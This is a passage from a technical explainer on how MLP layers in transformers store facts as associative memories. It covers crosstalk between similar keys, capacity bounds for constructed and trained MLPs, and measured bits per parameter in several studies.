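Capacity treats a rare fact and a common one as equally important, whereas people ask about some facts far more often than others. Earlier work measured the average error over questions instead. Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories*, studied how this error depends on the amount of training data and the size of the memory. In their model the frequency of the i-th most common fact falls in proportion to i^(−β), a pattern known as Zipf's law. *A Tale of Tails* (2024), which builds on the same model, summarizes the result as

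error ≈ T^(−(1 − 1/β)) + d^(−c)

Here T is the number of training examples, and c depends on how strongly the memory stores facts of different frequencies. The T term comes from facts missing from the training data, since a fact rarer than about one in T probably never appears there. With β = 2, this term halves when the data grows fourfold. The d term comes from the memory's limited size, and more data does not reduce it.

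A memory that keeps only the 46,500 most common facts from an infinite list fails on about one question in 75,000 when β = 2. When β = 1.2, rare facts account for a much larger share of the questions, and the memory fails on about one in ten. A memory can therefore be far too small for all the facts and still answer most questions, provided that training leaves out the rare ones. A sum with equal weights includes the rare facts too, and each added fact increases the noise for every other.

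Cabannes and colleagues did not find the limit of 1/2. According to Giorlandino and colleagues, the number of facts grows in this line of work but the number of possible answers stays fixed, so the task is more like sorting items into a few classes.

### What random vectors leave out

The capacity depends on the number of different answers. If every fact has one of the same two answers, only d numbers computed from the matrix determine which answer scores higher, so the capacity grows with d instead of d². More generally, with M answers the scores depend on at most M × d numbers, so part of the matrix goes unused when there are fewer answers than dimensions. Nichani and colleagues exclude this case by requiring a different answer for every fact. Real facts often share an answer, since thousands of people were born in London.

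The theorems also treat the keys and values as given. Nichani and colleagues justify this by noting that the whole network uses the embeddings, so they cannot be arranged to suit a single memory. In a real model, training adjusts the embeddings together with the other parameters.

Some departures from pure randomness don't affect capacity. Real vectors often vary much more in some directions than in others, but Giorlandino and colleagues show that this alone makes no difference as long as the vectors remain Gaussian and use all the dimensions; the matrix can compensate for the uneven variation.

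That argument does not cover clusters of similar keys, such as the pair for Latvia and Lithuania, because random vectors almost never produce them. In that example, the memory misread about 8% of such pairs at a load of only 0.09, which is below the Hebbian limit. So a model can confuse similar subjects long before its memory is full.

When a memory with random keys exceeds its capacity, noise alone determines which wrong answer it returns, so when queried for the capital of Latvia, it would be as likely to return Cervantes as Vilnius.

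## What the nonlinearity of the MLP changes

Unlike a linear memory, an MLP can hold more facts if its hidden layer is wider, because the nonlinearity changes how the memory compares a query with the stored keys.

Let φ(k) be the hidden vector that the first matrix and the nonlinearity produce from a key k. It has m entries, where m now stands for the number of neurons. The second matrix can then be a Hebbian memory that stores hidden vectors instead of keys:

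W₂ = v₁φ(k₁)ᵀ + v₂φ(k₂)ᵀ + … + vₚφ(kₚ)ᵀ

For a query q, it returns

W₂φ(q) = K(k₁, q)v₁ + K(k₂, q)v₂ + … + K(kₚ, q)vₚ

where K(k, q) = φ(k) · φ(q). The function K is a kernel, a measure of similarity that replaces the plain overlap k · q in the formulas for signal and crosstalk. Ideally it would be 1 for the right key and 0 for all others.

A nonlinearity does not automatically produce a good kernel. If the first matrix is random and the nonlinearity is ReLU, two orthogonal keys get hidden vectors with a cosine of about 0.32, because activations are never negative and all hidden vectors therefore share a component. Two keys with a cosine of 0.8 get hidden vectors with a cosine of 0.83. A plain Hebbian sum over these vectors would have more crosstalk than the linear memory.

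### Raising the overlap to a power

Nichani and colleagues get around this in their Theorem 2 by using one function of the key to write a fact and another to read it.

1. Draw each neuron's input weights w at random from a Gaussian distribution. For keys of length 1, w · k is then a standard Gaussian number, and the numbers for two keys have a correlation equal to the keys' overlap.
2. When the memory is read, the neuron's activity is σ(w · q). To write fact i, add vᵢ × hᵣ(w · kᵢ) to the neuron's output weights, where hᵣ is the Hermite polynomial of degree r. For r = 2 this is x² − 1, up to scale, and subtracting 1 removes the part that all keys share.
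3. Hermite polynomials of different degrees average to zero against each other. Over many neurons, the product of the writing and reading functions therefore averages to a constant times (kᵢ · q)ʳ.
4. With enough neurons, the output is close to the sum of all the values, each weighted by the r-th power of its key's overlap with the query.

A power shrinks small overlaps much more than large ones.

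| Overlap | Squared | Cubed | Tenth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 (two random keys in 1,000 dimensions) | 0.0009 | 0.00003 | practically 0 |
| 0.8 (Latvia and Lithuania) | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.11 |

In the earlier example, with 10,000 unrelated facts in 1,000 dimensions, an exact squared kernel lowers the noise on the comparison between Riga and Vilnius from 0.14 to about 0.008. Lithuania's fact still contributes 0.64 to Vilnius's score, so the margin only grows from 0.2 to 0.36. Squaring therefore removes nearly all the crosstalk from unrelated facts but leaves most of the crosstalk from the similar one. It also gives some protection against facts of unequal strength, since Vilnius now displaces Riga only if the Lithuanian fact is more than 1.56 times as strong, compared with 1.25 times before.

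Even powers have a drawback when many facts share an answer, because squared overlaps are never negative and so cannot cancel. If 5,000 unrelated facts have the answer London, their squared overlaps with any query add up to about 5, five times the signal. The same facts would typically shift London's score in either direction by about 2 in the linear memory and by less than 0.01 with cubed overlaps.

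The full proof by Nichani and colleagues uses an odd power. Unlike their theorem for linear memories, their theorem for MLPs does not require every fact to have its own answer. They also trained ReLU networks on facts with only 32 possible answers, and the number of facts these networks could store grew in proportion to md. A linear memory could not use the additional weights with so few answers.

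### The number of neurons sets the limit

The kernel is an exact power only with infinitely many neurons. The full proof splits the noise on the margin into a part that comes from the kernel and a part that comes from having finitely many neurons. Raising the kernel's power makes the first part negligible. The second part, whose variance is proportional to p/(md), remains at any power. Theorem 2 therefore guarantees that the MLP stores all p facts once md exceeds p times a power of log p. The exponent on log p is large, and Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) put it at 12 in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*.

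Garcia and colleagues reduce it to 1 with a simpler design based on the gated layers of newer models. Each neuron takes two random projections of the key and multiplies them:

φ(x) = (Ax) ⊙ (Gx)

Here A and G are suitably scaled random matrices, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The second matrix is the plain Hebbian sum. On average the kernel equals (k · q)², with a random error of about 1/√m. For a layer with m = 4,000 neurons this error is about 0.016, so a random overlap of 0.03 shrinks only to a random number of around 0.016, roughly half its original size, instead of to 0.0009. To get the full benefit of squaring, the layer would need about d² neurons, or a million for d = 1,000.

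A different nonlinearity would not help much. Each key's hidden vector has m entries, and when there are many more than m of these vectors, all of equal length, their squared overlaps must average at least about 1/m. Garcia and colleagues use this to show that, for random keys and values, no other kernel from m neurons can improve on their result by more than logarithmic factors. The nonlinearity makes the overlap between unrelated keys depend on the number of neurons, which designers can increase freely, instead of the dimension of the stream.

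The noise on a comparison is calculated as in the linear case. Each fact contributes about 1/√m through its key multiplied by √(2/d) through its value, so p facts together contribute about √(2p/(md)). For 10,000 facts, d = 1,000 dimensions and m = 4,000 neurons, this is 0.07, half the linear memory's 0.14. The margin of 0.36 for Latvia is then about five standard deviations instead of one and a half, and the 8% error rate for such pairs falls almost to zero. This requires three matrices with 12 million weights in total, compared with one matrix of a million.

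Taking the worst case over all facts and competitors adds a logarithm. For random keys and values, Garcia and colleagues prove that with high probability

smallest margin ≥ 1 − C√(p log p/(md))

where C is an unspecified constant. The 1 is the signal and the rest is the crosstalk. All margins are positive once md exceeds a constant times p log p. A counting argument shows that no memory can need fewer weights than this, apart from the constant, if each weight holds a fixed number of bits. In this sense the design is optimal. Its weights, however, need a precision that grows with log d, so in bits the proof falls short of the limit by a logarithmic factor.

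Since the kernel here is an even power, this design should have trouble with answers that many facts share, such as London. The experiments would not reveal this problem, because each answer in them belongs to exactly one fact.

### Crowded keys and crowded answers

For arbitrary keys and values, Garcia and colleagues describe crosstalk with two lists. When the query is about Latvia and the comparison is between Riga and Vilnius, the first list contains the kernel between Latvia's key and the key of every other fact. The second contains, for every other fact, how much its value favors Riga over Vilnius. The crosstalk is the dot product of the two lists. The general bound is

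smallest margin ≥ C·S − √(p log p/(md)) × P_key × P_value × P_align

where S measures the strength of the signal and each P is a penalty relative to random vectors.

P_key grows with the length of the first list, so it is large when a key has many close neighbors. For 10,000 facts and 4,000 neurons, Lithuania alone would raise this penalty for Latvia by only 8%. Forty countries, each as similar to Latvia as Lithuania, would raise it to about 2.7 times its usual value.

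P_value grows with the length of the second list. It is large when many stored answers lie along the direction that separates two competing answers, so that almost every fact raises the score of one relative to the other. If the two competing answers are similar, the signal S drops as well. Suppose the vectors for Riga and Vilnius have an overlap of 0.5 instead of 0. With the squared kernel, the margin is then (1 − 0.64) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.18, half of what it was. The first factor is the reduction from similar subjects, and the second is the reduction from similar answers.

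P_align depends on the angle between the two lists. It is large when the facts that the query activates are also those whose answers favor one competitor. A single pair of neighbors has its main effect on P_align. For 10,000 random facts, the cosine between the lists is usually about 0.01, and the Lithuanian fact alone raises it to 0.08. Estonia's fact does no harm in this comparison if Tallinn's vector is equally similar to those of Riga and Vilnius, no matter how close Estonia's key is to Latvia's.

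The alignment penalty ignores signs, so it also counts helpful crosstalk, such as that between Lyon and Marseille, as harmful. The bound still holds, but it is pessimistic for such facts.

### How well the bounds and the construction did in tests

For random keys and values, the bound followed the measured smallest margin closely (R² of at least 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect fit) as Garcia and colleagues varied the number of facts and neurons. This is a meaningful test because the predicted curve depends only on p, m and d. With crowded vectors the fit was almost as good, at 0.95 or more, but that result is less impressive because the square root and the three penalties multiply out to the length of the first list times the length of the second times the cosine between them. That product is the crosstalk itself, except that the bound takes the largest value of each factor separately. The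 good fit mostly shows that using these separate maxima loses little accuracy.

The tests also covered only one kind of crowding. The team stored 128 facts and stretched all the keys, all the values, or both along one common axis. This makes all the stretched vectors somewhat similar to one another, whereas countries, cities and people presumably form many small clusters.

They also recorded the inputs and outputs of the MLP in the middle layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, at 500,000 positions in Wikipedia text, and used random samples of these pairs as "facts" for their own MLPs. The bound again fitted well for up to 128 pairs. For p between 512 and 16,384 pairs, the number of weights needed to store them with 98% accuracy grew roughly as p log p. So vectors from a real layer are not too close together for this kind of memory. However, the pairs are not facts about the world, and they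 were stored in newly built MLPs rather than in Qwen's own.

To compare sizes, the team looked for the smallest MLP that stored every fact in a random set, with up to 16,384 facts in 128 dimensions. The simplest form of Nichani and colleagues' construction needed 10 to 104 times as many parameters as the best version of the new one. That best version, which differs from the one in the theorem, chooses A and G by least squares to suit the facts at hand and then whitens the hidden vectors.

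Whitening here means multiplying the second matrix by the inverse of the hidden vectors' covariance, a table of how strongly each pair of neurons is active together. Apart from a tiny correction for numerical stability, this is the least-squares memory of Kohonen and Ruohonen applied to hidden vectors instead of keys. It can help more here because there are more neurons than dimensions. In the linear memory with 10,000 facts, least squares barely lowered the score of Vilnius relative to Riga. With 4,000 neurons and the squared kernel, the same type of calculation lowers it from 0.64 to about 0.46. In the tests, whitening also helped most when the vectors were crowded, and without it the construction no longer followed the p log p rate in those cases.

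MLPs of the same type trained by gradient descent were 6 to 10 times smaller than the best constructed ones, or 4 to 8 times smaller when the vectors were crowded. The theory accounts for how storage grows with size, but not for how efficient trained MLPs are. Whatever makes them more efficient might also change how much crosstalk they have.

### A construction without crosstalk between keys

In December 2025, Dugan and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the one behind the Hebbian design, had already reached the p log p rate in a different way. In their MLP, an encoder turns each key into a short code, and a decoder, which is a single matrix, expands the code into a vector of length d that points to the answer.

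The encoder computes each number in the code with a separate group of neurons. The neurons have random gates, and the group's remaining weights come from solving one linear equation per fact, rather than from adding facts together. If the group has at least as many of these weights as there are facts, a solution exists for almost any set of keys, including very similar ones. Latvia's key then gives exactly the code for Riga, with no contribution from Lithuania.

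Interference arises only among the answers. Their codes overlap because they are much shorter than d, but the decoder must still produce a vector that scores highest with the right answer. Random projections preserve angles well enough that a code length of about log M/ρ² suffices, where M is the number of answers. ρ, which the team calls decodability, is the hardest answer's margin with the best possible output vector, divided by the lengths of the vectors involved. The best output for an answer can differ from the answer's own vector. For example, if two answers' vectors point the same way but one is twice as long, only an output in the opposite direction ranks the shorter one first.

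Decodability predicted the MLP size needed for a given set of facts with an R² above 0.97, for both constructed and trained MLPs. The largest overlap between any two answers predicted it poorly, with an R² of about 0.44 for constructed MLPs and 0.10 for trained ones. One very similar pair of answers is therefore weak evidence of how large an MLP has to be, even if it is the pair the model is most likely to confuse.

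The encoder-decoder MLPs needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than those of Nichani and colleagues, but about 20 times as many as trained MLPs. When Dugan and colleagues kept the encoder-decoder structure but trained both parts by gradient descent, that last ratio fell to about 4.

The two designs store facts at the same rate, although similar keys interfere in only one of them. Trained MLPs also store facts at this rate, so we cannot tell from the rate which design they resemble, or whether they have crosstalk between keys at all.

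### Why a barely positive margin fails inside a transformer

Both designs guarantee the right answer for the exact key, but attention delivers a slightly inaccurate key. If the margin is barely positive at the exact key, it may be negative a short distance away.

In the earlier recall task with meaningless tokens, Garcia and colleagues first trained the attention part only to pass on the key in the prompt, so it could not learn any facts. They trained the inserted MLPs, which had 16 to 256 neurons, on 2,048 random facts in 128 dimensions. The accuracy of the whole block closely followed the share of keys whose margin was large enough to withstand the noise, rather than the share with a positive margin. In separate measurements, the distance between query and key grew with the number of meaningless tokens, and the smallest margin fell linearly with that distance.

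Another of their experiments used 16,384 real pairs of books and authors, in sentences such as "The author of 1984 is George Orwell". An MLP trained only to rank the right author first recalled every author when tested alone but only about 90% inside the transformer. One trained to reproduce the author's whole vector reached 99.8%.

Garcia, Liu and colleagues, in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, a blog post about this work, give the error in the query that their design tolerates as

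√(d/(p log p))

For 10,000 facts in 1,000 dimensions, the tolerated error is about a tenth of the key's length, ignoring constants. The formula does not include the number of neurons, so widening the layer does not increase the guaranteed tolerance. If the extra neurons are used to store more facts, up to the limit where p log p is proportional to md, the tolerated error shrinks as 1/√m. The claim that transformer blocks can store facts at the optimal rate therefore depends on attention becoming more precise as the memory grows. This was not yet a serious obstacle in the experiments, which went up to 8,192 facts. Inside the block, the best constructed MLPs needed at most three times as many parameters as trained ones.

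The nonlinearity also does not move the boundary between two neighbors. As a query moves from Latvia's key to Lithuania's, the answer still flips from Riga to Vilnius halfway, because the query overlaps equally with both keys there and squaring keeps the overlaps equal. An encoder that separates the two keys perfectly has to change its output from Riga's code to Vilnius's over the short distance between the keys, so it must be sensitive to small changes in the query.

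Dugan and colleagues found such a trade-off. They stretched the embeddings by varying amounts to spread them more evenly before training an MLP on them. More stretching let the MLP store more facts, but a transformer could retrieve a smaller share of the stored facts. This drop accompanied a larger Lipschitz constant, the greatest factor by which the MLP amplifies a small change in its input.

In these experiments, the researchers had to prevent the attention layer from memorizing the facts itself. They checked this by swapping in an MLP that stored different facts and testing the block without further training. The block passed only with modifications not found in ordinary language models, such as removing the residual connection around attention and holding some of the attention matrices fixed. By the looser criterion of accuracy on the training facts, the same blocks stored two to eight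 times as many facts, presumably because attention stored some of them.

### Whether trained MLPs are Hebbian memories

The claim in the 2026 paper's title is based on a theorem that any MLP is exactly a Hebbian memory once its hidden vectors are whitened. The proof has three steps. Let B be the second matrix of any MLP.

1. Choose p inputs xᵢ and record the outputs yᵢ = Bφ(xᵢ).
2. Form the Hebbian sum of these pairs, divided by p. Since every output is B times a hidden vector, the sum equals BΣ, where Σ is the covariance of the hidden vectors.
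3. Multiply by the inverse of Σ. The result is B.

The theorem is correct, but it uses only the fact that the output is linear in φ, so it holds whatever φ is, however B came about, and whether or not the outputs are right. An MLP with random weights is also a whitened Hebbian memory, and its "stored facts" are whatever it outputs for the chosen inputs. Choosing other inputs gives a different list of facts for the same MLP. The only condition is that Σ has an inverse, which requires at least as many inputs as neurons. The calculation is a linear regression on data without noise, which always recovers the coefficients that generated the data.

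The theorem shows that a Hebbian memory with the right kernel can imitate any MLP, which justifies looking for good designs among such memories. It is not evidence that gradient descent stores facts by adding them up. Garcia and colleagues analyze only constructed MLPs in one-layer transformers, and their list of open problems in the blog post includes how pretrained language models store facts.

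The identity also does not determine how much crosstalk an MLP has, because the division of the MLP's output into signal and crosstalk depends on which inputs one counts as stored facts. If one chooses exactly as many inputs as there are neurons, and their hidden vectors are linearly independent, the whitened kernel between any two of them is zero, so there is no crosstalk. If one chooses more inputs, the same MLP has some crosstalk. A measurement on a trained model therefore has to define the keys in some independent way.

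## How much knowledge fits in a parameter

Researchers can measure how much a model has stored from its answers alone, without defining its keys. The usual unit is the bit, the information in one choice between two equally likely options. Choosing one of M equally likely answers takes log₂ M bits, so choosing from a list of 1,000 takes about 10 bits. A model that stores 2 bits per parameter needs about 5 parameters to store such a fact.

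Bits also measure partial knowledge. If the model gives the right answer a probability of q, it has stored log₂ M + log₂ q bits about the fact. With M = 1,000, a blind guess has q = 1/1,000, which gives zero bits. If training raises q to 1/32, the model has stored about 5 of the 10 bits, although it will still usually answer wrong. Two models with the same number of bits can therefore differ greatly in accuracy. One might store all 10 bits for half of its facts and none for the rest, while the other stores 5 bits for every fact.

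A model can sometimes guess a real fact from other things it has learned, such as a person's nationality from their name, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model stored the fact. Capacity studies avoid this problem by using random data, which the model can't infer from anything else.

### Three measurements on trained models

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) invented between 10,000 and 10 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They turned these into short English biographies and trained GPT-2-style models on them from scratch. The attributes and pronoun together carry 47.6 bits per person. The name adds between 4 and 14 bits, because the model also has to learn which of 160 million possible names occur. To find out how many of these bits a model had stored, they added up its prediction errors on the names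 and attributes only, so fluency in the surrounding English didn't count towards the total.

When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored slightly over 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. This held for models from 1 million to 500 million parameters, almost regardless of their depth and width. Models learned the whole dataset almost perfectly if it contained no more than 1.8 bits per model parameter. At that ratio, storing facts about a million people, at about 55 bits per person, would take roughly 30 million parameters. With only 100 exposures per fact, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter, so a rare fact needs about twice as many parameters. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits made almost no difference, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

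Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small GPT-style models on random tokens instead of text. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits. They trained models on increasingly large sets of sequences and measured how much each model shortened a description of the data. The saving grew with the dataset until it levelled off at an average of about 3.5 bits per parameter for 16-bit training and 3.8 for 32-bit training, so doubling the precision of the weights increased the amount stored by less than a tenth. They summarize the capacity of GPT-style models as 3.6 bits per parameter.

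In the most recent study, *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (October 2026), Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that recalls every fact in a random set. Each fact links a subject and one of three relations to an object, and every subject, relation and object has its own token. The minimum width rose only from about 3 for 45 facts to 19 for 49,920. A logarithmic curve fitted these measurements, and a statistical test rejected a power law. The team therefore describes capacity as growing exponentially with width, in contrast to the linear growth in earlier studies.

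That contrast depends on leaving out the embeddings. In the largest test, the model has only 4,617 attention and MLP weights, and the facts come to 152 bits per weight. A weight stored as a 16-bit or 32-bit number cannot hold 152 bits, so most of the information must be in the embedding table, which gains a row with every new subject and makes up 99% of that model's parameters. When Basareh and colleagues counted all the parameters, they found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter in their six largest tests, which again fits the linear relationship.

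They also kept the number of facts at 9,216 but replaced 9,216 subjects and one relation with 96 subjects and 96 relations. The table then had far fewer rows, and the required dimension rose from 6 to 45. By the author's calculation from these figures, embeddings fell from 99% to 26% of the parameters, but total storage fell only from 2.2 to 1.8 bits per parameter. The other weights can evidently store a lot when there are too few embeddings to do so.

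### Why the figures differ

All three rates count every trainable weight, but they come from different tasks.

| Study | Material | Exposures per item | What counts as stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies | 1,000 | Names and attributes, including partial knowledge | About 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies | 100 | The same | About 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | Tens of thousands | Every token, including partial knowledge | About 3.6 |
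| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts | Up to 40,000 | Answers only, all of which must be right | 2.0 to 2.2 |

The exposure count for Morris and colleagues is an estimate based on their training settings of a million steps with 2,048 sequences per step. For a model of 6.9 million parameters and a dataset just large enough to fill it, this comes to about 57,000 views of each sequence. The extra repetition may explain some of the difference between their result and Allen-Zhu and Li's, but Basareh and colleagues allowed up to 40,000 exposures and still found little more than 2 bits per parameter.

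Their models had to meet a harder condition, however. A single wrong answer among 49,920 counts as a failure, whereas Morris and colleagues credit a model for any token it makes more predictable. A biography model must also recognize the same fact in many different sentences, while a model storing random sequences faces no such variation. Since the studies changed several of these conditions at once, we cannot tell from their figures how much each one matters.

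Training settings can even change how fast the required dimension appears to grow with the number of facts, N. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, it grew roughly as N^0.75 instead of logarithmically. Any measured capacity is therefore a lower bound on what the architecture can store, and better training may raise the measured value.

Basareh and colleagues also cite a proof that about √N parameters are enough to memorize N facts. This does not contradict a limit of a few bits per parameter. N independent facts contain at least N bits, so each of the √N parameters would have to hold about √N bits, or 1,000 bits for a million facts.

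### The linear limits in bits

The earlier limits for linear memories can be put in the same unit. The conversions here are the author's calculations. A memory with p facts and p possible answers holds p log₂ p bits, and its matrix has d² entries, so

bits per entry = p log₂ p/d² = load/ln 2 ≈ 1.44 × load

The best matrix, with a maximum load of 1/2, holds about 0.72 bits per entry. The plain Hebbian sum, with a maximum load of 1/8, holds about 0.18 bits per entry. These are limits for very large matrices. In 1,000 dimensions, the corrected formula's estimate of 67,000 facts comes to 1.07 bits per entry.

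The measured rates of 2 to 3.6 bits are roughly three to five times the limit of 0.72. Part of this gap comes from counting partial knowledge, since the limit applies to a memory that ranks every right answer first. Under the looser shortlist criterion, with a shortlist of 1% of all answers, a matrix can hold 0.123 facts per entry. The right answer then outranks about 99.6% of the others, which provides about 8 bits of information per fact, so each entry holds about 1 bit.

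In the loosest version, the right answer only has to score higher than the average of all its competitors. The formula then gives 2 facts per entry, each worth 1 bit because the memory only narrows the answer down to the upper half of the list. Morris and colleagues cite the same maximum of 2 bits per parameter from early work on perceptrons, the simplest neural networks. A memory this loose would be useless for answering questions, even though it holds almost three times as many bits as one that answers everything correctly.

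The models of Basareh and colleagues answered every question correctly at more than 2 bits per parameter, so partial credit cannot explain the result. The more likely reason is that training adjusted the embeddings. Trained embeddings can hold information about which answer belongs to which subject, and in the narrowest models they must. The theorems for linear memories use random vectors, which hold no such information.

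The nonlinearity also helps, because an MLP can still use additional weights when many facts share an answer, which a linear memory can't do. Many facts in the biographies share an answer, since there are only 263 employers and 100 majors.

In the results of Basareh and colleagues, deeper models hold more facts mainly because they have more weights. There is little sign that depth also helps by letting early layers prepare better keys for later ones. At a fixed width of 8, going from one layer to 16 raised the number of facts from 730 to 4,850, which they point out is less than proportional to the number of layers. If every parameter is counted, however, each of the seven depths they tested works out at between 1.9 and 2.4 bits per parameter, with no upward trend. The deeper models also used up more of the fixed training budget before converging, so longer training might still favor them.

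By the same formula, 2 bits per parameter would correspond to a load of about 1.4, nearly three times the maximum for a linear memory. This does not mean that trained models are overloaded, because the load compares the number of facts with the number of entries in one linear matrix, while the 2 bits are an average over embeddings, attention and MLPs.

### The share of the MLPs

We can't infer how much a model's MLPs store from the whole model's bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li trained versions of GPT-2 without MLP layers, and with 1,000 exposures these still reached about 2 bits per parameter. They stored less in total because they had fewer parameters, but in this setting attention and embeddings can store facts at about the same rate as a complete model.

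With 100 exposures, removing the MLPs lowered the rate by a factor of more than 1.5, but making them much smaller had a negligible effect. MLPs therefore seem to matter more for learning a fact from few repetitions than for the final capacity. After 100 exposures, GPT-2 also stored up to 1.3 times as much as models with gated MLPs, the type Garcia and colleagues based their construction on. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute this to gated layers being harder to train.

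These experiments show what the other components can learn without MLPs, but a complete model may divide the work differently. MLPs make up two thirds of the layer weights in a standard transformer, so they would store two thirds of what the layers store if every weight stored the same amount. These measurements cannot confirm that split, so even an exact count of the facts stored in a large model would not tell us how many are stored in its MLPs.

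### Whether real models are full

Allen-Zhu and Li extrapolate from their rate that a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits of knowledge, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together. Real training sets are far larger. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. Most of this text is not a list of facts, though, and many facts appear in it fewer than 100 times.

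Other text can also keep a model from reaching its capacity for facts. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed biographies with seven times as many tokens of "junk", text that was not worth remembering. Capacity fell by a factor of 20 for biographies with 100 exposures, but only by a factor of 1.3 for those with 1,000. Putting a special marker before every useful passage reduced the factor of 20 to 2, which suggests that capacity had been taken up by junk.

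In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tried to infer a model's size from its answers to questions about obscure facts. Li collected 1,400 questions on topics such as the founding years of institutions and the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Li then sorted them into seven tiers of difficulty using six reference models, ranging from one with 500 million parameters up to a leading commercial model. Each question belongs to the tier of the first model in this series that answers it correctly, and the last tier contains the questions that none of them could answer.

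A model's score is its average accuracy over the tiers. Among 93 models of known size, each tenfold increase in parameters raised the score by about 16 percentage points, and size explained 91% of the variation. Li used the fitted line to estimate the sizes of commercial models whose developers do not disclose them. The estimates do not use a number of bits per parameter, so they do not test one. The line is straight partly because of the method. Most of the reference models are 4 to 15 times larger than the one before, and every tier has equal weight, so one would expect the score to rise with the logarithm of size.

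Sturgeon and Chan (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that the code for the first version of the study raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said it did not. This favored small models, which would otherwise have lost more points for their many wrong guesses. They also flagged 9.4% of the questions as ambiguous or wrong. After they corrected both problems, the estimates for the largest commercial models fell from about 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models".

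The revised version, which provides the figures above, no longer deducts points for wrong answers and leaves out 89 questions. Its estimates now have a margin of about a factor of three in either direction. They also depend on how often a model refuses to answer. The estimate for Claude Opus fell from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, and Li attributes the fall to more frequent refusals rather than a smaller model.

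One result passed all of Sturgeon and Chan's checks, and it bears more directly on whether models are full. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models did no better on questions about obscure facts than older ones of the same size, although scores on reasoning tests rose considerably over the same period. If the older models had plenty of unused room, we might expect better training to fill some of it with facts. But developers may have focused the newer models' training on code and reasoning instead, so this is only weak evidence of a limit.

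A model can, however, miss many rare facts without being full. According to Li, a founding year takes about 9 bits. If the other answers in the test are similar, all 1,400 come to about 13,000 bits, which would fit into fewer than 10,000 parameters at 2 bits each. The smallest model in the comparison has 135 million parameters. It fails most of the questions because training gave it other things to learn, or showed it these facts too rarely. It is unknown whether any large commercial model is full.

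Li's comparison offers some evidence about where facts are stored. Mixture-of-experts models contain many parallel MLPs, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. In 41 such models, total parameter count explained 67% of the variation in scores, compared with 41% for the number of parameters used per token. Since most of the additional parameters are in the experts, this fits the view that MLPs store a large part of a model's facts.

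### Training past capacity

When Morris and colleagues trained models on random sequences, one model stored a total of about 3.6 million bits over a wide range of dataset sizes that exceeded its capacity. The smallest dataset in this range had 16,000 sequences, or 11.3 million bits, so the model stored about a third of the information in it. As the dataset grew further, the model stored fewer bits per sequence on average. With 4 and 8 million sequences, the total also dropped, to 2.95 and 1.98 million bits, or less than 1 bit per sequence. The team expects that longer training would have brought the total back up toward 3.6 million bits.

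These totals don't show how the model divides its capacity. A model with a third of the information might have memorized a third of the sequences completely, or it might know a little about every sequence. In the second case, it would give the right token a probability of about 1 in 180, compared with 1 in 2,048 for a blind guess, and would still almost always answer wrong.

When Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with real text from web pages, the models began to predict unseen text better at about the point where the training data exceeded the models' capacity. One explanation they offer is that a model without enough room to store examples separately has to share information between them. Similarly, Basareh and colleagues found that a narrower model could hold the same number of facts if a relation was symmetric, as between siblings, or combined two others, as "grandmother"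 combines "mother" and "parent". This saving appeared only after thorough tuning.

This kind of sharing could produce errors unrelated to crosstalk. A model that cannot store everyone's birthplace can still learn which cities are common birthplaces. It might then give a common answer of the right type regardless of the subject, which is called a relation-only guess. Crosstalk would instead favor the answer for a similar subject if similar subjects have similar keys, and a random answer otherwise. A model could make any of these three kinds of error while storing the same number of bits per parameter.

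No one appears to have measured whether a model's wrong answers increasingly belong to neighboring facts as it passes its capacity. Published capacity results are totals of bits or shares of correct answers, and do not track which fact a wrong answer belongs to.

Li compared the wrong answers of different models, but did not relate them to the models' capacity. When two models from different companies both got an obscure question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 2% of the time on average, compared with 30% to 55% for models that share most of their weights. This suggests that many errors depend on a model's particular weights, as errors from crosstalk would. It does not rule out simple guessing, because a question about a founding year has hundreds of plausible wrong answers, and two independent guesses would rarely agree.

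The synthetic biographies would allow a cleaner test. Each name has three parts, and in a set of 10 million people, everyone shares two of the three with about 110 others. Employers are assigned at random, so a wrong answer unrelated to the name would match a given near-namesake's employer only about once in 263 cases. If models trained past their capacity gave a given near-namesake's employer much more often than that, and the rate rose as the dataset grew, their errors would be nearest-neighbor substitutions. Attributing these errors to crosstalk would also require showing that the keys of near-namesakes overlap in the MLPs.

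## Overlap between facts in trained models

Researchers can directly record the keys of a trained model's second MLP matrix, which are the hidden vectors it receives. If two subjects have orthogonal hidden vectors, the matrix can return unrelated answers for them without crosstalk. In *How Linearly Associative Are Memories in Large Language Models?*, Gupta, Sindhu and Anumanchipalli (2025) measured the angles between pairs of these vectors in GPT-2 XL, Pythia and Llama 2. The vectors were relatively close to orthogonal for randomly chosen tokens, but significantly less so for the subject tokens used in factual recall, which the team takes as a sign of greater interference between facts.

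Garcia and colleagues recorded less crowded vectors in Qwen3-0.6B. That doesn't contradict this finding, because their vectors came from random positions in Wikipedia text and so are closer to the random tokens than to the subjects.

### What an angle can show

Subjects might overlap more than random tokens for two reasons. They are all names, so any activity that names have in common makes every pair overlap. Similar subjects may also share neurons that other subjects don't use. Only this second kind of overlap leads to nearest-neighbor substitution.

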